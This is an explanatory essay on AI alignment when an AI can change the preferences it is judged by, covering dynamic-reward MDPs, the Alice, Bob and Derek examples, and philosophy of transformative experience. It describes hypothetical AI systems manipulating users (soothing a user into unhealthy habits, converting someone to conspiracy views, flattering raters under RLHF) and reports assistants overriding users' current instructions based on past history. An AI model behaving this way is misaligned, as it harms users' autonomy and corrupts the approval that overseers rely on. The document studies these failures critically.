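# Which self counts when an AI has changed what a person wants

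## How an AI can change the preferences it is judged by

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Its usual methods treat a person's wants as fixed. Developers gather evidence of what somebody prefers, fit a numerical score to it, and train the system to raise that score. But people change, and talking to an assistant every day can change them. They may later judge the assistant's help by standards that it helped to form. Should their old preferences or their new ones have authority over what the assistant does?

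*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of Alice, a woman with health problems. She tells her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier instruction or her current one, much like a friend who agreed to hide someone's cigarettes and is now being asked for them.

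In a second version of the story, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Alice slides into a routine of unhealthy eating, is truly satisfied with it, and endorses what the assistant did. The Alice who made the rule would be horrified by the outcome and would call the assistant manipulative. The assistant's help has produced the approval that is supposed to justify it, a difficulty that a friend hiding cigarettes doesn't quite face.

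Alignment methods still mostly ignore cases where an AI changes the preferences it is judged by. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer for a user, so they don't account for changes in the user or in society.

### Preferences, rewards and influence

A preference is what a person favours when comparing options, or whole lives. Values are the deeper and more lasting preferences. Alice's wish for a burger tonight is a preference, while her concern for her health is closer to a value. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use a wider definition that includes any mental process that brings about liking or disliking, even automatic ones such as habits. This definition is useful here because AI systems learn about people largely from their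 behaviour, and habit drives behaviour as much as considered judgement does. The wider definition also has a drawback. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a record of what somebody chose leaves out why they chose it.

AI researchers represent a person's preferences at a given time with a reward function, a numerical rule that scores outcomes. They have to estimate this function, and the most common method assumes that the probability of a person choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from c and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. Choices are random at β = 0 and approach perfect consistency as β grows. Under this assumption, a click on a misleading headline is evidence that the person wants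 misleading headlines. Carroll and colleagues accept that estimates will contain such distortions. They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would return if run on that person now, moods and biases included.

Learning a fact is different from coming to value something new. If Alice orders from a burger chain because she has heard that it now sells good salads, only her beliefs have changed. Her aim has changed if she orders a burger because she no longer much cares about her health. Franklin and colleagues explain that psychologists distinguish cognitive states, which describe the world, from conative states, which aim to bring something about in it. Carroll and colleagues think that a mere change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, though they are less sure about cases like turning down breakfast right after eating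 it. Because they doubt that any learning method can cleanly separate preferences, beliefs and emotions, they combine all three into one variable, which they call the person's "cognitive state". The separation is hard in Alice's case because the assistant's soothing may have persuaded her that the risks are small or made her care less about them, and she might give the assistant the same ratings either way.

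Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's reward function is likely to develop under the AI with how it would be likely to develop if the AI did nothing. The AI influences the person if these probabilities differ. Influence in this sense isn't necessarily bad, and a good tutor would have a lot of it. The definition also includes changes that the AI did not aim to cause.

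Philosophers often discuss adaptive preferences, which a person forms or alters because their options were poor or narrow. Jon Elster studied this pattern under the name "sour grapes". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a recommender system, built to maximise immediate enjoyment, that shows more and more short, fast, stimulating clips until the user's attention span shrinks and longer material loses its appeal. A user who comes to prefer short clips because the feed offers little else has formed an adaptive preference.

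The philosopher L. A. Paul built an argument about rational choice on transformative experiences, which teach a person something they could not have known otherwise and also change their core preferences. AI companionship is a plausible example. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that relationship-seeking AI, which behaves as though it wanted a bond with the user, can lead users to see it as a "friend" rather than a "tool" and create demand for more AI companionship. Whether it changes core preferences is less clear, since someone might want more AI companionship without their other preferences changing. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) reported that over time people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

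### A model in which the person moves too

Much of this research uses a standard model called the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over some number of steps, called the horizon.

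Carroll and colleagues change this model so that the scoring can change as well. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the states of the world;
- Θ, the cognitive states the person can be in, each written θ;
- A, the actions open to the AI;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given where both stand and what the AI does;
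- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

The transition function describes how an action can change both the world and the person. When the assistant orders Alice's fast food, dinner arrives, and Alice may also become slightly more inclined to eat fast food. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which assigns a reward to every step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. People ordinarily make similar judgements. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what her friends should do with her car keys once she is drunk, even though she knows she will disagree when the time comes.

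Carroll and colleagues argue that a single reward function can't replace the extra machinery just by treating the person's state of mind as one more fact about the world. Such a function may score each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which is already a controversial choice about whose preferences count. Otherwise, it leaves open which preferences should do the scoring, and the problem remains unsolved.

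### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Their main example has one state of the world and two possible Bobs. At each step the AI either shows Bob conspiracy videos or does nothing. The videos make him a conspiracy theorist; if the AI does nothing, he goes back to his natural state of mind. His two reward functions score the AI's actions like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows the videos |
|---|---|---|
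| By Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| By Bob's altered preferences | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies whichever state Bob is in. The original Bob's preferences are against the videos even when Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, and the altered Bob's preferences are for them even when he is no longer one.

Suppose the AI acts H times and shows Bob the videos k times. By his original preferences, the total is 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k, which falls with every showing, so the best policy is never to show them. By his altered preferences, the total is 100k − 100(H − k), or 200k − 100H, which rises with every showing, so the best policy is always to show them. Over three steps, never showing the videos scores 30 by his original preferences and −300 by his altered ones, while always showing them scores −300 and 300. A policy that mixes the two actions is not the best by either set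 of preferences.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous because no policy is optimal under all the reward functions the person could come to have. An ordinary Markov decision process can never be ambiguous in this way, since it has only one reward function.

The example depends on its numbers. If the altered Bob were indifferent to the videos, doing nothing would satisfy both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues defend their figures as what a learning method might plausibly return if it had Bob rate every possible step in each state of mind. A man who despises conspiracy theorists may well give his worst rating to being shown their videos after becoming one. The exact sizes of the scores matter less than they seem to, because multiplying or dividing all the altered Bob's scores by a thousand would not change either Bob's favourite policy, and the two would still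 disagree.

The sizes of the scores start to matter once a designer adds together scores from different versions of Bob. Systems already in use come close to doing this. For example, a recommender system that learns from clicks gets each click from the user as he is at that moment. In Bob's case, the first video gets −100 because the original Bob scores it, and each later video gets +100 because the altered Bob scores it. The total over three steps is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Over three or more steps, the policy with the highest total is to convert Bob at once and keep him converted, even though he objected at the start.

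Defenders of this kind of addition can reply that if the conversion were really so bad, the original Bob's penalty should be larger the longer he would have to live with it, and the sum would then come out against the videos. Carroll and colleagues respond that this amounts to letting the original Bob adjust his ratings to win. The altered Bob could raise his own ratings in return, and the two could keep doing this with no natural stopping point.

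### The same numbers in another story

Most readers will feel that the original Bob is right and that the altered one is a product of bad influence. Carroll and colleagues test that reaction with a second example that has the same states and payoffs but a different story. Diana is tired and lies on the couch scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her as she is. By her tired preferences, doing nothing scores 10 and a nudge scores −100. By her energised preferences, doing nothing scores −100 and a nudge scores 100, even when she is tired and will not want it. Here the influence looks fairly welcome, and many people would say that the energised Diana speaks for her better self.

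If Bob's AI should leave him alone and Diana's should nudge her, then no general rule based only on the numbers can give the right answer for both, because their numbers are identical. Which self counts must therefore depend on something besides the numbers.

The argument is strongest for people who think that at least some influence on people's preferences is plainly good. Carroll and colleagues grade converting Bob as undesirable, nudging Diana as hard to assess, and leaving her alone as more or less acceptable. She may have every right not to be bothered. By those grades, a cautious designer could do nothing in both cases and commit no clear wrong. But then the personal trainer would never train anyone, and the same caution would severely limit educational assistants and therapy chatbots, where beneficial influence may be the main point of having the system.

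Another reply is that the model leaves too much out. A fuller description would record that conspiracy videos mislead people and exercise doesn't. Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could elicit and encode everything relevant in practice. The missing information might include how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which is about AI trained on people's moral judgements, separates "legitimate" changes of mind, which a system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires understanding what caused the change.

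Another candidate is what people want to want. Franklin and colleagues call these meta-preferences, and they can concern preferences a person already holds or ones they might acquire. The DR-MDP has no direct way to express them, since its reward functions score what the AI does and what happens, but not the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring that change too. This would help where a person's selves agree about the change, but a converted Bob may be glad of a conversion his earlier self opposed, and then his selves disagree about their meta-preferences as well.

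Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed six main answers to whose preferences should have authority. One is the earlier self, who set the terms before the AI changed anything. Another is the later self, who has lived through the change and knows what the new life is like. A third answer is to judge both selves by a standard outside the person's preferences, such as health or the range of things the person is able to do and be. A fourth is to count all the selves and look for a policy that is good enough for each. In a fifth, authority depends on how the preference came about, so one formed through evidence and reflection would carry weight that one formed through deceit would not. The sixth is the uninfluenced self, the person they would have become if the AI had not acted on them.

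## The case for the earlier self

When Alice told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, parents, advertisers and doctors had already influenced what she wanted, but the assistant had not. Nobody could therefore suspect it of having produced the judgement behind her instruction, though they could suspect this of all her later judgements.

Alice also gave the assistant its authority to refuse. An assistant that declined to order a burger without her instruction would be meddling, but this one is doing a job she gave it. She meant the instruction for exactly those moments when she would want something else, so it would be useless if her next request cancelled it.

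People arranged to have their later wishes overruled long before AI. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he asks for release. He does ask, and they tighten the ropes. Few readers think the crew wronged him.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should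 think of him as having ceased to exist. Parfit thought that if the man does ask in middle age, she could plausibly believe that he cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger man. A defender of the earlier self can agree with her without believing that there are literally two men, because the young Russian wanted a promise that would hold against his own later request.

### Scoring every moment by the first preferences

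Carroll and colleagues turn this view into an objective for an AI. The AI should choose the policy π that maximises

E_π[ Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Here θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start. The situation s and the action a change from step to step, but the function that scores them stays the same, so a dinner ten years from now gets the score that today's Alice would give it.

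Developers come close to this objective whenever they train an AI on a frozen preference model. They fit the model to what a user wants, stop updating it, and then train the AI to score well on it over long simulated conversations. The match is only approximate because this method assumes that the user's preferences don't change while the developers collect them.

The appeal of judging an AI by a person's initial preferences is that it cannot raise its score just by changing what the person wants. Under this initial-reward objective, the AI would no longer benefit from soothing Alice, because her later satisfaction would not count and her unhealthy meals would score as badly in the last year as in the first. Carroll and colleagues accept that this removes the direct incentive to change what she wants, but they show that an AI pursuing the objective can still trap people in their old preferences,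 push them out of those preferences, or make them miserable.

### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues say an individual is locked in when an AI unnaturally keeps them at one reward function. If a therapy chatbot's developers learned a user's preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, training on those preferences would teach the chatbot to encourage the patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. The problem is starker if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences. The best policy for those preferences is to keep showing him the videos, and if he lost interest on his own, the AI would convert him again, against his wishes at that time.

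An AI can also lock in a person's preferences by blocking quite small experiences. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a human and a robot earn points for finished dishes. The human also has favourite chores, and doing a chore makes her like it more. At first she cares only about delivering plates. When she crosses the kitchen and finds nothing to do there, she could easily carry an onion to a pot on her way back, which would raise the score. But carrying one onion would make her like both chores equally, and she might then play in a way that delivers fewer plates. A robot that serves her initial preferences therefore has a reason to stop her from carrying it.

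Carroll and colleagues doubt that relearning a person's preferences from time to time is enough of a remedy, because a person who is already locked in may repeat that they want to stay as they are. They also consider an AI that plans afresh at every step from the person's current preferences, which amounts to retraining as often as possible. This AI leaves Bob alone if he still has his original preferences, but keeps him converted if they have already changed.

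The same loop can run through a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes language models that learn from people's preferences while their output influences those preferences. It argues that fitting a separate model to each user doesn't break the loop and only divides one large echo chamber into many small ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* proposes that rapidly updating an assistant's picture of its user could prevent part of the lock-in. That seems right when the user has changed for her own reasons and the assistant is out of date, but updating is much less promising when the assistant has kept her from changing.

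Frequent updating also abandons the view it was supposed to repair, because the latest reading of the person's preferences always overrides the earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues compare the initial-reward objective to Parfit's present-aim theory, which holds that people should act on their present aims and give no special weight to future ones. They add that the comparison may hold only if the AI keeps replanning. Under the present-aim theory, the middle-aged Russian should act on the aims he has in middle age, so his younger self has no claim over him.

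Assistants can hold people to their pasts even when nobody has trained them to do so. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) studied assistants that remember their users, and found that some used those memories as grounds to contest or redirect new instructions. When an assistant substituted something else for what the user requested, people still finished their tasks, but the result was less faithful to their instruction. When it resisted openly, people finished fewer tasks, though what they sent was faithful. The study concludes that history should inform the assistant, but the present choice should have authority. This doesn't quite defeat the case for following Alice's first instruction, because she asked her assistant to overrule her. An assistant that only infers a commitment from someone's old conversations lacks the earlier self's permission to enforce it, which is half of the case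 for doing so.

### Derek the reluctant poet

An AI that keeps scoring outcomes by a person's present preferences can still change that person. The outcomes those preferences rank highest may come with a different state of mind, and pursuing those outcomes will bring it about too.

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit to show this. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life. An assistant that serves his original preferences would still push him to become one, and would keep pushing after its own influence had caused him to lose those preferences.

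The Derek who now exists scores his life at −10 per step. After a hundred such steps his total is −1,000, and it continues to fall for as long as the assistant keeps him at his desk. The assistant pushes him because the ambitious Derek gives a higher score to a step spent as a poet than to a step spent otherwise. The present Derek's score does not enter that comparison, so the best policy would be the same if that score were −10,000. This is why Carroll and colleagues can say that the objective may lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes for the person, judged by the preferences they have at the time.

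The other example is less natural but has a complete set of numbers. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, which he scores at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences but −5 by his new ones, because he still falls short and now worries about it.

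Some researchers accept side effects like these because they assume that accidental influence is generally milder than influence an AI has an incentive to seek. Derek's case gives little support to that assumption. A better defence is that Derek said he wanted poetry even without happiness, and that people often endure years of misery for work they believe in. This defence would be strong if the later Derek still believed in the work, but he no longer wants to be a poet, so he gets the misery without the purpose that was supposed to justify it.

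Replanning doesn't help him either. An assistant that consults his current preferences at each step motivates him while he is ambitious and leaves him alone once he is unhappy. If his old ambition comes back, the assistant starts motivating him again.

### Looser commitments

A defender of the earlier self could drop the frozen objective in favor of something closer to Ulysses' arrangement, such as a commitment that the person can revoke. If Alice can revoke hers on the spot, it won't bind her at the moment she made it for, so a delay before the revocation takes effect makes the commitment more useful.

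The economist Robert Strotz argued in 1955 that people can break their own plans without any change in their underlying preferences, because of how they discount the future. Suppose that eating a burger is worth 10 to Alice on the night she eats it, that skipping it is worth 15 to her the next day, and that she divides the value of anything D days away by 1 + D. Five days beforehand, the burger is worth about 1.7 (10/6) and skipping it about 2.1 (15/7), so she plans to skip it. On the night itself, the burger is worth 10 and skipping it only 7.5, so she wants to eat it. Now suppose that any change to her instruction to skip burgers takes five days to come into effect. On the night of the craving, she can only change the instruction for a meal five days away, and for that meal she still prefers to skip the burger, as her earlier self did.

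The delay therefore stops a craving but lets a settled change of mind through, and nobody has to decide which of the two Alices is wiser. Its weakness is that it lets through every settled change, even one the assistant spent a year producing, because a converted Bob can easily wait five days.

An expiry date has a similar limit. Ulysses' ropes effectively had one, since the crew would untie him once they had passed the island. For Derek, a commitment that ran out after twenty steps as an unhappy poet would cap the damage at −200. But the decision whether to renew it would then fall to the person as they are after years with the assistant, which is the same problem retraining has.

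*Constructive Alignment* suggests instead limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both at each step and in total. The proposal allows for natural changes in preferences and mainly targets large or rapid changes driven by the system, especially those that leave the person worse off. This is an improvement for someone who wants protection without having their preferences frozen. But the size of a shift is a crude measure, and a cap that stops an assistant from converting Bob could also stop a good tutor from giving a student a new vocation.

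The most promising restriction is to bind people to earlier commitments only where they foresaw the change. Ulysses knew what the song would do to him and that its effect would pass. The condition also explains why an assistant shouldn't hold a user to an old remark that she never meant as a rule. Yet the young Russian meets it, at least on a loose reading, because he foresaw that his ideals might fade. He couldn't foresee the reasons he might have by then for giving them up. If foresight has to include those reasons, the condition protects far fewer commitments.

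### Where the earlier self should win

The case for the earlier self holds up fairly well against these objections when it concerns addiction or foreseen temptation. A man who wakes most mornings wanting to stop drinking, but drinks most evenings, knows in advance that he will be tempted. He can ask an assistant not to order alcohol after six, and the next morning he will usually be glad that it refused. Economists have studied such arrangements for decades, including how people recruit friends and other enforcers to hold them to their own rules. Carroll and colleagues observe that an AI could be a firmer enforcer than a person, provided that the user can't switch it off. They also observe that the desirable course of action is already clear in these settings. The man's earlier preference prevails partly because his later, sober self agrees with it, so this example gives little reason to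 prefer the earlier self when the disagreement lasts.

Moral growth can be a lasting change. Many readers side with the young Russian, but they may be siding with his generosity. In a reversed version of the story, a young landowner who despises the peasants makes his wife promise never to let him give them anything, and in middle age he comes to see them as his equals. He bound himself just as deliberately, but hardly anyone would want her to keep the promise. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that an AI should follow the judgements people make when they have deliberated over the information before them. Those may well be the later judgements, and this reason for following them doesn't depend on liking the new view.

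The earlier self is a poor guide to parenthood for a different reason. Suppose a woman of twenty-five tells her assistant to protect her career from every distraction, then has a child at thirty-two. Her initial reward function counts an afternoon at the playground as lost work, so an assistant that still followed it would fill her calendar with work. She may have foreseen that a child would change her, but on L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience she couldn't have known what that would be like. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* adds that such experiences are mostly inaccessible to AI assistants as well, so an assistant that held her to her values at twenty-five could steer her away from motherhood without either of them knowing what she had missed.

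## The case for the later self

The woman who told her assistant to protect her career is now thirty-two. She remembers living for her work, and she now also knows what an afternoon at the playground with her child is like. If she and her younger self disagree about how the assistant should fill her calendar, it seems odd to side with the younger self, who knew less.

### Choosing a life one cannot picture

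People deciding whether to have children usually try to imagine what it would be like, compare that with life without children, and choose whichever seems better. In decision theory's more precise version, the chooser gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that someone who has never had a child can't assign those values.

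Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour while living her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that before she sees red, Mary can't tell whether it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly, so she can't judge how good or bad seeing it would be. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is another example, though it rarely changes anyone's life. She thinks having a first child is also epistemically transformative, and that it usually changes the parent's core preferences, which makes it personally transformative.

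Her argument then runs as follows:

1. People who choose by imagining parenthood need to know how good or bad it would be for them.
2. That depends largely on what it would be like.
3. Nobody can know what it would be like before having a first child.
4. So nobody can choose rationally in this way, whether they decide to have a child or to stay childless.

Paul notes that a life with a child might have negative value by a person's present preferences but positive value by the preferences they would have as a parent. Her conclusion is about rational choice, though, and she doesn't say that the parent's judgement should prevail. A defender of the later self has to add that a ranking with no rational basis shouldn't bind someone who has since learned what the new life is like.

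Paul considers some ways around the problem. One is to use a rule that doesn't require knowing the probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but the chooser still has to know how bad the outcomes are. A diner can apply this rule to an unfamiliar seafood dish because he has eaten good and bad seafood before. Another is to ignore one's own feelings and go by statistics. Paul cites an analysis of survey data in which no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than non-parents, though she grants that the evidence is mixed. Even if Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, following those figures would mean staying childless, which Paul finds bizarre. An assistant that advised Sally based only on other users' satisfaction would put her in much the same position.

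People still have to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul proposed in a 2014 book that they ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Someone who does can rationally choose the experience for the sake of the discovery, because the choice fits a preference they already have.

The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that this gives no way to value one discovery above another, so it can't help a person whose options would all transform them. She prefers to think of such choices as aspiration. A person learning to appreciate wine, for example, has only a vague idea of what she is after, but she can act on it and improve it as she goes. Another worry is that wanting to find out what parenthood is like shows little concern for the child.

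Paul's proposal could justify an assistant helping a user become someone new because she wants to find out who that would be. It does not justify the assistant soothing Alice out of her worries, since Alice never chose to find out who she would become.

### What testimony can tell the earlier self

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, deny that people must know what an experience is like to judge its value. They imagine a free funfair attraction, the Mystery Closet, which gives visitors an experience almost none of them have had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them report having greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to go in. People who have never been tortured can likewise tell that they would hate it. Mixed reports are useful too. If half of the people who try durian quite like the taste and half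 find it slightly nauseating, Mary can treat the two reactions as equally likely. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument, if it worked, would apply to almost every decision, because even accepting a first date might one day lead to parenthood.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman makes a similar argument in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), and also doubts that parenthood is so mysterious. She has a sister seven years younger, and she had watched a close friend raise a baby. When she had a child herself, loving it felt much as she had imagined.

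Paul replies that a person who relies on testimony isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like for them. She thinks people making such personal decisions need to assign the values themselves for the choice to be authentically theirs. This is a fair point about how people want to choose, but it leaves the earlier self with more authority than the defender of the later self would like. If the woman of twenty-five had listened carefully to mothers she trusted, her view of motherhood would have had some basis.

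But the mothers she listened to would also be later selves, so anyone who relies on their testimony already assumes that people who have been through a change can judge it. If the Mystery Closet worked by making people love whatever had happened to them inside, thousands of glowing reports would be very weak evidence.

The remaining argument for the later self is that she has lived on both sides of the change. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that the better of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who has experienced both prefers, and a defender of the later self can say something similar about lives. This slightly overstates what she has experienced because, as Harman observes, each person knows only her own life from the inside. The mother remembers being childless at twenty-five, but she has to imagine being childless at thirty-two, with seven more years of work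 and friendship behind her.

### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the later self's judgement part of their standard for a good nudge. A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, as when a cafeteria lists the healthier dishes first. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off, "as judged by themselves".

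On the usual reading, a nudge passes this test if people say afterwards that they are better off for it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that the test depends on what they would say if they had time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought. He adds that they should judge the nudge itself as well as the choice it led to, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. These conditions offer some protection against a manipulative AI. If Bob likes conspiracy videos only because he believes them, the evidence might change his mind. They offer much less protection when an AI has changed what somebody values without misleading them.

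Sunstein (2017) argues in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the test works well in many ordinary cases. A man with heart disease wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him reminders, and he is glad to get them. A smoker who has long wanted to quit finally quits because of the gruesome pictures on the packet. Such people approve of the nudge by standards they already held. Sunstein also surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 percent said they had an issue with self-control.

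The test can fail when the nudge helps to create the preference. Sunstein describes an employee whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, which she comes to prefer. If the employer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred that one. Because she would approve either way, the employer can't use her approval to choose between the plans. Sunstein thinks the employer would then have to consider her welfare directly, or look at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He still finds the test useful because it rules out nudges that people would end up disliking.

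Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, restate this difficulty for transformative experiences. They find that the test is indeterminate where people might be happy whichever option they chose. They suggest that standards of welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be measured on a common scale. Their finding matters more for an AI that can shape its user's preferences in many directions, because the test rules out fewer outcomes when the AI could bring her to approve of more of them.

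Pettigrew's story of the Happy Parent shows how the test can go wrong. He imagines that he has no children and is deciding whether to adopt. He prefers the child-free life, which leaves him time for friends and volunteering and money for projects and causes he cares about. But he has talked to enough parents to expect that, if he adopted, he would love the child so much that he would prefer life as a parent. Suppose the government nudges him into adopting and his preferences change as he predicted. He is then glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet the government has steered him away from the life he wanted, knowing that this would change what he wanted. Pettigrew's first reaction is that the nudge is illegitimate, though he revises that verdict once he assigns numerical values to the two lives.

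### Why being glad is not enough

The Happy Parent could have nudged himself with the thought that he would be glad later. Harman (2009) examines this kind of reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. It often works well. When Harman was choosing between working on a paper and seeing a film, she realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. But a fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way about having a baby. She would love the child and wouldn't wish it away, but Harman thinks she clearly should still wait.

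Pettigrew gives his own version of one of Harman's cases. Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child conceived while she carries it will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits, that risk disappears. Deborah would much rather have a child without that risk. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love the child so much that she prefers having that child to having any other, including the healthier one she would have had by waiting. She will then be glad she didn't wait, but that is a terrible reason to conceive now.

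Harman denies that the later Deborah is confused or that love has warped her judgement. Parents can reasonably be glad that a particular child exists while accepting that a different choice would have been better. More evidence or time to reflect wouldn't change Deborah's mind, so the idealised version of Thaler and Sunstein's test doesn't help either. The mistake is to use her later preference to judge what she should have chosen. That preference is reasonable because she is attached to her child, but when she was deciding whether to wait, neither the child nor the attachment existed, and her decision was going to create both.

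Harman contrasts preferences with beliefs. If someone knows she will believe something next year, on better evidence and with no loss of judgement, she arguably should believe it already, because a belief is supposed to be true and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change as people become attached to new things. This suggests that the later self has more authority on some questions than on others. The mother of thirty-two is a good source on how tiring a baby is and how much joy it brings. Her preference for her present life is weaker evidence that she should have chosen it, because it comes partly from loving someone her younger self had never met.

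Harman thinks her point applies beyond the case of a new child, which matters here because most of what an AI changes has nothing to do with one. A recruit may come to value the toughness and respect for authority that the army instilled in him, but she argues that this doesn't give him a reason to enlist beforehand. On her account, being glad of a choice is normally good evidence that it was right, but that evidence can be defeated by facts such as misleading evidence, attachment to somebody, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. A student who is glad that her tutor made her practise, because she passed an exam she had always wanted to pass, has none of these problems. The stakes are highest when an AI has changed a user deeply, but such a user may well be unable to identify with the person she would have been, and then her approval is weak evidence.

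Asking which choice would leave a person gladder doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just managing. She knows that a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, and that she shouldn't have one. She will be mildly glad of her prudence if she doesn't, but if she does, she will love the child and find it unbearable to think that it might not have existed. Her love would make her gladder of her choice than prudence would, so anyone trying to maximise her eventual gladness would tell her to have the baby.

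### Training an AI to please the final self

Carroll and colleagues express the later self's authority as the final-reward objective. The AI should choose the policy π that maximises

E_π[ Σ R_θ_H(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Here θ_H is the person's cognitive state after the AI's last action. That final self scores every step, including those taken before the person changed. The motivation is that people generally refine their wants over time, so the best evaluation should be retrospective. The objective also avoids some of the problems with deferring to the earlier self. If Derek ended up as an unhappy poet, for example, his misery would count against the assistant that had kept him writing.

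The AI can affect which self does the scoring, because the final self's preferences, unlike the earlier self's, depend on what the AI does. If the AI's last action is to show Bob a video, the altered Bob scores everything, and the highest possible total is 100H, which comes from showing the videos every time. If its last action is to do nothing, the original Bob scores everything, and the highest possible total is 10H, which comes from never showing them. Under the final-reward objective, the AI therefore converts Bob over any horizon, even a single step, and the original Bob's protest no longer counts once he changes his mind. When each Bob scored only his own moments, converting him didn't produce a higher total until the third step.

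The comparison also depends on how generously each Bob scores. If the altered Bob's numbers were a thousand times smaller, the best total under his scoring would fall to 0.1H, and the AI would leave him alone. The objective rewards the AI for producing whichever judge gives the highest marks, even if that judge is not the wisest or best informed. In Alice's story, soothing her is a good strategy because it makes her easy to satisfy.

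Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a language model's answers after reading them and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This training can reward a model for winning approval by any means, such as flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The similarity is loose, because reading one answer will rarely change anyone's core preferences. It is closer when people rate an assistant after months of using it, because the assistant has had far more time to shape them.

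### Asking before and after

If the later self's approval is suspect because the nudge helped to produce it, one natural repair is to require the earlier self's approval as well. Pettigrew considers a version of the test that poses its question both before and after the nudge. The child-free man would object to the government's plan beforehand, so the nudge into adoption fails the test. An AI that acted only with both approvals would also leave Bob alone, because the original Bob objects to the videos, and it wouldn't soothe Alice into unhealthy eating. Adding the earlier question needn't spoil a nudge that works only when people are unaware of it, because the question is still hypothetical and designers would have to predict the answers.

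The drawback is that the earlier self regains a veto, which she may use against changes she would have had good reason to welcome. The young landowner who despised the peasants would have refused any influence that led him to see them as equals. And if, as Paul argues, people can't judge a transformative experience in advance by imagining it, then agreeing to one on the basis of imagination is no more rational than refusing it on that basis.

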